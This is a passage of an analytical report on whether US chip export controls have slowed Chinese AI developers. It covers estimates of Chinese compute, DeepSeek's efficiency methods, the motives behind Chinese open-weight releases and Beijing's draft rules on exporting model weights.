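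By this estimate, doubling Chinese developers' compute would move them forward by three to six months. The best Chinese models trail by about six or seven months, so this would remove between roughly half and nearly all of the lag. The real effect would probably be smaller, because a developer close to the frontier has fewer of its rivals' discoveries left to copy and so gains less from extra chips than the formula suggests. Still, the calculation shows that the controls could be having a large effect even though the lag is short.

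### How much compute China has

McGuire's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia is the most detailed estimate of the shortage. He wants the controls to stay in place, but he states his assumptions, so readers can see how much his results depend on them. For each year, he multiplies the number of AI chips each company makes by the processing power per chip, which he takes from the companies' published plans.

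Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to 400,000 (people familiar with Huawei's plans). McGuire's median scenario assumes 400,000 and his high scenario assumes 800,000. For Nvidia, he starts from chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million chips in 2025, and assumes growth of 50% a year. The table gives McGuire's figures, except for the median share for 2026, which is half the high share.

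| Year | Huawei chips, median | Huawei chips, high | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | Under 3% (median), 5% (high) |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 2% (median), 4% (high) |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 1% (median), 2% (high) |

Huawei's share falls even though its output at least doubles every year, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire calculates that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. The gap is widening mainly because of American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Huawei cannot use foreign factories for advanced AI chips, and China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, seems unable to get past a manufacturing generation that Nvidia last used in 2020. Under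 Huawei's own plan, its new chips for 2026 would have less processing power than the Ascend 910C, the best chip it was already selling.

The comparison covers only Huawei and Nvidia, so it leaves out other Chinese chip designers and the chips that Google and other American companies design for themselves. Nvidia also sells its chips to buyers all over the world. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts from December 2025. McGuire uses advertised performance, which may overstate what Huawei's chips can do, since DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100 in practice. Still, his conclusion could hold despite large errors. If Huawei made five times as many chips in 2026 as in his high scenario, its output would still be only a fifth of Nvidia's.

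At least one control has cut Chinese production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million AI dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2025. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so that would be enough for about 750,000 chips. But SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000, because it did not have enough high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had restricted in December 2024. If that is right, the memory rule alone kept Huawei from making more than half of the chips it could otherwise have made that year.

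Chinese developers can also get chips made outside China, but these are much harder to count. In 2023 and 2024, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in breach of the rules, according to McGuire. At two dies per chip, that is almost four years of Huawei's output at its median 2025 rate. He thinks TSMC may have made most or even all of the 910B and 910C chips. If so, China's own factories have contributed even less than the table suggests.

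Renting may have provided even more. In a January 2025 interview in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said ByteDance was a top customer of American cloud companies including Oracle and Google. He said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. This capacity is a poor guide to how many AI chips they could use, because not all of it was for AI and nobody has published a breakdown. Patel also said that Chinese companies were building some of the data centres themselves. McGuire, writing eleven months later, found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster abroad. Because experts disagree about whether such data centres exist, any estimate of total Chinese compute is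 very uncertain.

Smuggling adds an unknown amount to China's supply of chips. Spending is a rough check on these estimates because it does not depend on counting chips. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. By the formula above, a sevenfold gap in training compute would mean a lag of about nine to 16 months, longer than evaluators have measured. Chinese companies must be making up the difference with rented chips, distillation or better methods, or by putting a larger share of their compute into training.

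### What the H200 would have changed

McGuire also estimated the effect of Nvidia selling China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, which would be about 9% and 3% of the computing power Nvidia produced in those years. Three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could make on its own in any year until 2028 or 2029. By his figures, they would provide more than twice as much as Huawei's entire 2026 output, even in the high scenario.

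McGuire then imagined Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sharing the chips equally. Each would get 750,000 in 2026, enough to build a single data centre nearly three times as powerful as Colossus was in late 2025. He expected this to let DeepSeek and others close the gap with American models much more quickly.

None of this has happened, because Nvidia shipped so few H200s. The calculation is more useful for estimating what China could have bought without export controls. Before 2022, China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, which McGuire thinks almost certainly represented more than 9% of the computing power Nvidia sold. Three million H200s would therefore not have been an unusually large purchase for China. It is less certain that Chinese companies would have found the money. McGuire attributes their low spending mainly to a shortage of chips to buy, but they also have less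 capital than their American rivals, and he does not separate the effects of the two.

### GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times, gives the most specific evidence so far that American measures have delayed Chinese models. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November but was behind schedule. Reuters attributes the delay to American developers getting better at stopping rivals from distilling their models, and to the new rule, which restricts computing power abroad. Almost everything else in the report comes from unnamed sources.

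| Claim | Basis | Status on 26 November |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Two people | Had happened, unless it came out in the last days of the month |
| Defences against distillation partly caused the delay | One of them | One person's explanation |
| The computing rule could push GLM-5.5 into early 2027 or later | The same person | Forecast |
| Defences against distillation have slowed Moonshot | A person familiar with the matter | One person's explanation |
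| Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more | A different person, describing Moonshot's internal expectation | Forecast, if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing |
| Kimi K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027 | The same person | Personal estimate |

Only GLM-5.5 had actually been delayed, and the source blamed this partly on the defences against distillation. The computing rule was probably too new to have contributed much. Z.ai did not reply to Reuters before publication. On 23 November it had released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If this is even partly true, the delay to GLM-5.5 matters less than it seems.

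Moonshot has more to lose, because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due around January 2027. If K4 slipped about six months to mid-2027, the frontier would gain about seven points on Epoch AI's index in that time at its recent pace. Moonshot could make up some of those points by improving K3, as it did with K3.1 Pro in the autumn.

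The person who described Moonshot's expectations also said that computing capacity in China could not fill the gap. The company's reported actions are consistent with this. Another person told Reuters that Moonshot has looked for more chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Reuters also cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. But Moonshot's forecast assumes that it loses all overseas access. It may keep some, because BIS may grant licences, some operators may keep serving it illegally, and smaller data centres are exempt.

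Chinese developers complained about chips long before the rule on renting. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has since repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, including in the December 2025 technical paper on DeepSeek-V3.2. These complaints are probably sincere, because they fit the production estimates and a company gains little with customers or investors by admitting that it cannot get enough of its main input. Companies do have some reason to exaggerate, since blaming chips excuses a weaker model and helps anyone who wants Washington to relax the rules.

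### The case against the controls

The best evidence that the controls have failed is that Chinese developers narrowed the gap while the controls were in force. In 2022, some experts put China's lag at three years or more, and it is now about six or seven months. The compute used for frontier training runs has grown about 300-fold since the autumn of 2022, at a rate of 4.2-fold a year. If access to chips decided everything, China should have fallen steadily further behind over that period.

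This is a serious objection to the claim that chips alone decide who leads. It is weaker as evidence about the controls, because they leaked badly for most of those four years. TSMC's dies, the rented data centres and the foreign subsidiaries provided compute that the rules were meant to deny. Chinese developers had partial access to American chips while they were catching up, so their progress doesn't show that they could have caught up without it.

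Someone who thinks the controls have failed could reply that leaks are part of the policy. Officials knew about chip rentals in South-East Asia for years, and the shortage the rules create makes evading them more profitable. It is fair to judge export controls by how governments actually enforce them, but leaky controls may still slow a country down. Access to rented chips can end at short notice, as Moonshot is discovering, and smuggled chips probably cost more and come without the manufacturer's support.

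Another argument for selling chips to China is that it would keep the country dependent on American suppliers. If Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's chips, they would write software for those chips, and Huawei would lose the customers whose money and feedback it needs to improve. According to McGuire, the H200 decision was made partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it would earn billions from the sales, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

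McGuire answers that Huawei already sells everything it can make. If Chinese demand for AI chips far exceeds supply, an H200 adds to China's total instead of replacing a Huawei chip, and Huawei loses no sales. This argument is convincing while the shortage lasts but weaker over a decade, because developers who have adapted their software to Huawei's chips may keep using them once there are enough, whereas they would have stayed with Nvidia if they had never had to adapt.

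China's refusal to import the H20 weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on the United States. McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and the only other explanation he considers is that Beijing did not understand how short of chips it was. He does not consider that the Chinese government may have been willing to accept slower AI progress for a while to preserve demand for its own chipmakers. If so, offering to sell chips is not enough to keep China dependent.

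### What would settle it

A lag of six or seven months could exist whether the controls made no difference or kept China from catching up, so measuring it more precisely will not show whether they slowed Chinese AI, though several other observations could help.

The price of computing power inside China is one measure of whether the controls have made chips scarce. If they have, an hour on an H100 should cost noticeably more in Shanghai than in Singapore or Texas, after allowing for electricity and taxes. If the prices are about the same, enough chips are getting through. Idle capacity would also suggest that chips are not scarce, and a developer with unused chips could not blame a slow release on the controls.

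The new rule also provides a rough test of the chip controls, because it affects some developers more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers train on both Nvidia and domestic hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. If the chip controls matter, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down after February 2027 compared with DeepSeek and Z.ai. If all four keep up their pace, either developers are evading this rule too or chips were never the main constraint.

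Defences against distillation tightened at about the same time, which complicates this comparison. Kyle Chan told VOA that these defences should take effect sooner than limits on remote computing and mainly affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while the computing limits should affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. A developer that keeps releasing minor updates but delays its next large model is probably short of chips, while one whose minor updates also stall may be short of training data.

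Easing the controls would also test whether they had slowed Chinese AI. If Nvidia had shipped millions of H200s in 2026 and Chinese models had then improved faster, allowing some months for training, that would be strong evidence that the controls had been holding them back. Nvidia shipped too few for 2026 to provide that evidence. The gap in the rules for foreign subsidiaries between May 2025 and May 2026 might have provided it, but nobody knows how many chips went through the gap.

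The evidence so far suggests that the controls have lengthened China's lag. Huawei ran short of memory after the United States restricted it, DeepSeek says it lacks compute, and Moonshot went abroad for chips and expects to slow down without them. These cases show that the shortage is real, but estimating how many months it has added to the lag still depends on rough calculations like the one above.

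Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind leading American ones in the near term. He told VOA that the real benchmark would be how well Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether China's domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If models trained only on Chinese chips keep pace with the US frontier, the chip controls will have lost most of their power to slow Chinese AI, even if they slowed it earlier.

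## Have the controls pushed Chinese developers to innovate around them?

Some critics think the controls have made Chinese companies better at AI than they would have been with free access to American chips. They argue that a developer that cannot buy more chips has to get more out of the ones it has. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which used to lose customers to Nvidia, also gain a home market with much less foreign competition. And companies that fear losing American technology have more reason to use open models, which they can run and modify on their own machines. If these effects are large enough, the controls will speed up the industry that Washington wanted to slow. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, sets out much of this case, and *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,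 makes the argument about chips.

All of these effects could be real without the controls backfiring. To backfire, the controls would have to prompt responses that Chinese companies would not have made anyway, and those responses would have to be worth more than the compute the companies lost.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek is the critics' favourite example. It released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. It trained both mainly on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

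V3 is a "mixture of experts". In an ordinary network, every parameter helps to process every token (a word or part of a word). A mixture of experts has many of its layers divided into smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3's router picks 8 out of 256, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's hardware. V3 can therefore store about as much as a very large network but needs much less computing per token.

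This probably explains most of the compute that DeepSeek saved. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses. Llama also took about 11 times as many chip-hours to train on a similar amount of text (30.8 million against 2.8 million, according to the blogger Willison). DeepSeek's other techniques may mainly have made up for the extra work of running a mixture of experts on chips with slow connections.

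One of those techniques saves memory. A model uses all the earlier tokens to write each new one. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token, so longer texts take more memory. V3 stores a compressed version of these lists and computes what is needed from that. This cuts the memory they take up by up to 93.3%, so the same memory can hold up to 15 times as much text. The saving matters most when people use the model, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes millions of long answers.

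DeepSeek also did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and an H800 can process about twice as many per second. Their larger rounding errors can spoil training, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for the most sensitive steps.

For R1, DeepSeek worked on V3's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes a first version, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics, programming or logic question. Simple rules rewarded an answer for being correct and for following the required format. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

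advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format but only four are correct, and a correct answer earns one extra point. The correct answers then have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. The usual method needs a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each question. Here the group's average serves as that estimate, which takes less computation.

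R1-Zero's score on a math competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then used reinforcement learning. It followed this with training on about 800,000 more examples, most of them correct answers written by an earlier version of the model, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

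A chip shortage was not necessary for inventing reasoning models, since OpenAI had far more compute when it released a preview of o1 in September 2024.

### What the training cost leaves out

The $6 million figure in DeepSeek's V3 paper leaves out earlier research and experiments, a limit stated in the paper itself, but many people concluded from it that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. DeepSeek reached the figure by multiplying just under 2.8 million chip-hours by a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*. DeepSeek gave an even narrower figure for R1, a training cost of $294,000, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

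| Amount | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | Training R1 on 512 H800s, starting from V3 | The cost of V3 |
| $5.6 million | V3's final training run on 2,048 H800s | Earlier research and experiments |
| About $1 billion | 50,000 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek reportedly had, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s | Staff and running costs |

The 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4% of the reported 50,000, a number DeepSeek has not confirmed. American companies also use most of their R&D compute for things other than final training runs, so this is not evidence of deception. But comparing one company's final run with another's entire budget makes no sense. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* makes a fairer comparison, between the roughly $6 million that V3 and R1 cost together and the tens of millions that rival models probably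 cost.

### Necessity or the usual trend?

Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that even this smaller saving was normal. His essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, calls for stricter enforcement of the controls, and his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's", so an equally good model should by then have cost about a quarter as much. Amodei also thought V3 was enough worse than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again, to an eighth of Sonnet's. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3 cost slightly less than a fifth as much, which would put DeepSeek a little behind the trend Amodei estimated.

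This conclusion depends heavily on Amodei's guess. In 2020, his team estimated that better algorithms alone made training 1.68 times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ordinary developer would have spent about $9 million on a model like V3, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million would have been well ahead of the trend. Amodei thinks progress has sped up since then, and he is probably right, but outsiders cannot check Sonnet's cost or his opinion that V3 was worse by a factor of two. His claim that V3 was several times cheaper than comparable American models, not hundreds of times, is better supported.

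Amodei doubts that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because the company was not especially short of chips. He thought its reported 50,000 chips put it within a factor of two or three of the major American developers. Fortune (2025) reported that Liang Wenfeng had built one of the few Chinese stockpiles of more than 10,000 high-end chips before the controls began. The best work on efficiency came from one of the best-supplied Chinese developers, perhaps because finding efficient methods takes a lot of experiments. If scarcity were the main cause of efficiency, that work should have come from the developers with the fewest chips.

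Chan puts more weight on necessity. He says efficiency is more central to research at Chinese developers than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". DeepSeek has since developed a method that uses only some of the earlier tokens when processing each new one. Moonshot has built a model that can handle up to a million tokens at much lower cost, and Alibaba and Moonshot have compressed models to 4-bit numbers. American companies are also working on 4-bit formats, because efficiency saves them money too.

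Chan and Amodei could both be right. Because of the controls, Chinese developers may put more of their effort into efficiency, without their models getting cheaper any faster than American ones. The clearest case of a forced innovation is DeepSeek's work to get around the H800's slow connections, which a company with as many H100s as it wanted would have had little reason to do.

### What happens when rivals copy the method

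Suppose the controls leave a Chinese developer with one eighth of its American rival's compute, and the Chinese developer then finds a way to double its efficiency and publishes the method. The table shows each developer's effective compute, counting the Chinese developer's original amount as 1.

| | American developer | Chinese developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 | One eighth |
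| The Chinese developer doubles its efficiency | 8 | 2 | One quarter |
| The American developer adopts the method | 16 | 2 | One eighth |

Doubling compute efficiency would cut the Chinese developer's lag by roughly three to six months, according to the formula that relates compute to lag, but only until its rival adopts the same method. To catch up, the Chinese developer would need an eightfold gain that nobody else could copy. A company that keeps its discoveries secret might keep its advantage longer, but DeepSeek described V3's methods in detail. The Chinese developer could even fall further behind if its rival uses every published method and keeps its own improvements private.

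Both developers end up with twice the effective compute they started with. Amodei wrote that American companies would take any DeepSeek innovations they had not already found and apply them to models costing billions. If the controls caused DeepSeek to discover something it would otherwise have missed, they may have sped up AI in both countries without bringing China any closer to the frontier.

Efficiency is a bigger problem for controls that aim to keep a particular capability from China. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that efficiency gains have eroded the advantage the controls gave the United States, citing Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which ran on H20s that the rules then allowed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, a developer with one eighth of the chips it needs will have enough in 18 months without buying more, though the frontier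 will have advanced by then. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security similarly told The Cipher Brief that reaching any given level of capability takes less and less compute, while advancing the frontier takes more and more.

### Forks and efficiency papers

There is some evidence that restrictions make open models more attractive. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on GitHub, a website where programmers share code in projects called repositories. Programmers who want to modify someone else's repository usually make a copy, called a fork. Jin and colleagues counted forks in the weeks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking, and the export-control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

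Forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week among China-linked users and by 0.012 among US-linked ones. The first figure is equivalent to one extra fork of each repository every seven weeks. The difference of 0.131 could simply mean that Chinese programmers had become more active on GitHub in general, so Jin and colleagues also compared language-model repositories with others:

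(China − US, language-model repositories) − (China − US, other repositories)

The design is sensible, but the paper rightly claims only an association. The study had no data on where users lived, so it assigned forks made before 6 pm to China and later ones to the United States. If these times are in UTC, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" hours also cover the European working day and most of the American morning.

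Some of the rise in forks may have had other causes. China's National Day holiday fell in the week before the October 2022 rule, so part of the rise then may just reflect people going back to work. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and many Chinese programmers would have wanted to try it even without the rule. The comparison with other repositories helps account for the holiday but not for V3, which would have attracted people to language models in particular. With only four events, one or two such coincidences could account for much of the result.

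Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research on efficiency grew relative to American research after October 2022. They counted AI papers whose titles or abstracts used terms related to smaller models, cheaper training, lower memory use and similar topics, and tracked the gap between the two countries' counts. But China's output of AI research was growing faster overall, which would affect the gap even if researchers' priorities stayed the same. If 10% of AI papers in both countries were about efficiency and Chinese researchers began to write twice as many papers on every topic, this measure would show a large Chinese shift towards efficiency, though the share would still be 10%. Comparing the share of each country's AI papers that were about efficiency would better show whether priorities had changed.

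Chinese support for open source also began long before the chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace it to a 2015 government strategy. The controls therefore cannot have started that policy, though they may have strengthened it.

### Studies of patents

Patent applications are another way to test whether restrictions make Chinese companies more inventive. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields covered by US restrictions with other fields, before and after the restrictions. In the restricted fields, American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to the other fields, while applications by Chinese companies and by companies from other countries did not fall significantly.

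The study also found signs that Chinese companies were applying for fewer patents abroad. It suggests that losing access to American customers gave them less reason to innovate, which would be the opposite of what the critics claim. But a company that no longer expects to sell abroad has less reason to patent there, even if it invents as much as before.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) measures how much Chinese inventors depend on American science over a longer period. It picks out scientific phrases in Chinese patents and checks which countries' researchers have used the same phrases in their papers. The critics would predict growing self-reliance, but it would also be expected as Chinese science improves. Without a comparison like the one between restricted and unrestricted fields, the trend cannot show what the controls contributed.

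Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 study of firms by Han, Jiang and Mei in *Management Science* as evidence that the restrictions led Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own. This can make a company more self-reliant without improving its technology. For example, a company that swaps an Nvidia chip for a slower Chinese one may train worse models, at least for several years.

### Chips made in China

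Chinese chipmakers have won customers. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025, Chinese companies had 41%, about half of it Huawei's, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC. CSIS reports a projection of 50% for 2026. These shares overstate the growth, because the Chinese share rises when Nvidia sells less, even if Chinese companies sell no more chips than before. For example, if Nvidia's sales fell from 90 chips to 14 while Chinese companies went on selling 10, the Chinese share would rise from 10% to 42%.

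Chinese chip output is growing too. In April, Chan reported that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own. Huawei has made its new chip more compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's software, so developers can switch from Nvidia's chips more easily. CSIS counts at least nine Chinese companies that have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips.

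CSIS thinks the controls made Chinese companies more willing to buy from Chinese suppliers, which industrial policy had failed to do. Beijing has put an estimated $150 billion into the chip industry since 2014, but companies still preferred foreign products because they were better. Then the controls gave them reason to worry about losing their foreign suppliers. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. CSIS acknowledges that nobody has comprehensive data, and it says these gains probably come from equipment for older types of chip, which matter much less for AI.

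Beijing can also protect its chipmakers from American competition without US export controls. After the Trump administration agreed to H200 sales, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". The critics can reply that American policy made Beijing so determined. Chan supports this, but he dates the change partly to the first Trump administration, which stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept the most advanced lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) out of China. The controls of 2022 and 2023 reinforced an effort already under way.

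The main limit on Chinese chipmakers is now how many advanced chips they can make. The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Without them, Chinese factories have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which spoils more chips and makes each good one more expensive. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese-made version of the older machines. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. He also reports that Chinese factories hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years.

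So the protected-market argument is much stronger against controls on chips than against controls on equipment. Refusing to sell Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while refusing to sell lithography machines limits how many of those customers Huawei can supply. As long as Huawei sells everything it makes, extra customers can help it only over several years. Sanders expects China to build its own AI chip industry eventually, with or without the controls. If that is right, the controls have backfired only to the extent that they sped this up, and nobody has a good estimate of by how much.

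Domestic chips are also better suited to running models than to training them. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, whereas a company can divide its customers' questions among many smaller groups of chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Huawei chips to make up for each chip being weaker, though it uses more power than comparable American systems. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes using it to run DeepSeek's models. Some Chinese developers already train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips, by Triolo's account, but this does not show how well they would do with domestic chips alone. Huawei's chips can speed up training even if nobody trains on them, because a company that uses them to serve customers can keep more of its Nvidia chips for training its next model.

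## Why do Chinese companies release open weights, and how widely are they used?

Chinese developers publish weights mainly because openness brings them users, attention and trust that they would struggle to win with closed models. By most counts, people now download Chinese open models more often than American ones. It is much less certain that this use makes Chinese models improve faster.

### What a company gains

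Z.ai's flagship model was still closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs the company's product strategy, said in an interview that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind. R1 had shown that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API, the connection customers' software uses to send requests to the model. Li added that Americans "just don't accept your API" if it comes from a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to be open to enter their market. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes the interview.

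Customers who use Z.ai's API send their data to a company in China. If they run the model themselves, they keep their data and don't depend on Z.ai's service. Li speaks for his company, but as a product director he has little to gain from inventing customers' distrust, so this part of his account is believable.

Openness also appeals to developers who want to adapt a model. Stanford HAI says users liked V3 and R1 because the models were free to modify, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. Chinese companies have loosened their licences to attract such users. Alibaba restricted some of its Qwen 2.5 models to research in 2024, and DeepSeek's first V3 licence limited large-scale commercial use. In 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 and DeepSeek released R1, both stronger models, under licences that allow almost any use.

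A shortage of chips gives developers another reason to publish their weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve users and train their next models at the same time. If an American company runs Moonshot's Kimi on rented American servers, Moonshot gains a user without using its own chips. The article offers no data, but some companies' choices fit the argument. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no large clouds of their own and publish their best models, while ByteDance, which has much more computing power, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba is an exception, because it has China's largest cloud business but has also published more popular open models than anyone else. It can afford to give models away if they bring customers to its cloud.

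There is less evidence that releasing open weights helps companies recruit. Stanford HAI reports that researchers at Chinese developers see open release as a way to gain credibility abroad, and Tech Policy Press says it helps start-ups attract talent and investment. At Alibaba, the technical team reportedly wanted to publish weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. This suggests that researchers value openness, but it does not show that open developers hire better people.

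*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists undermining the revenue of American developers among its explanations for the open releases. Once a model's weights are public, any cloud company can offer it, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Closed rivals then have to justify charging more. But a latecomer trying to win customers would also offer low prices, so they are weak evidence that Chinese companies intend to hurt American ones.

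There is better evidence that Chinese companies put pressure on one another. Baidu's chief executive used to be one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, five months after R1. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for publishing and downloading open models, counted no releases from Baidu in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

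The Chinese government encourages open release but does not seem to have started it. Stanford HAI found that state support has come mostly through favourable conditions, such as public computing infrastructure and university research, and less often through direct subsidies. DeepSeek received little or no direct state support before its V3 model, and China's premier invited its founder to a high-level meeting only after V3 had attracted attention.

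The Chinese government has since found its own uses for open weights. Cheung and Wang explain that ministries, banks and the army can run an open model offline on classified data, and that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to published models. Open models also give China something to offer poorer countries. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a Shanghai-based organisation that promises to help developing countries with AI.

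### Closed Chinese models and Beijing's draft rules

Alibaba has never released the weights of all its models. It sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API, and in November 2026 it again withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports the November release and links it to Beijing's worries about hacking. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's decision could equally be about money, since it had kept Qwen 3 Max closed before the government proposed any restrictions.

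Those restrictions began to take shape in the summer of 2026. China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options that went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that met any of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

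- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it. No Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had passed this mark, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on overall performance, usage, safety or some other measure.

The third condition could cover almost any leading Chinese model, because the draft does not say whose rankings count. News reports also disagree about which models the draft covers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size and ranking thresholds apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists models trained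 on such data and models above the thresholds as separate categories.

The ministry says it wants to protect open source. The proposed export controls would exempt technology already in the public domain, and companies could get automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state newspaper Global Times. The controls were still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

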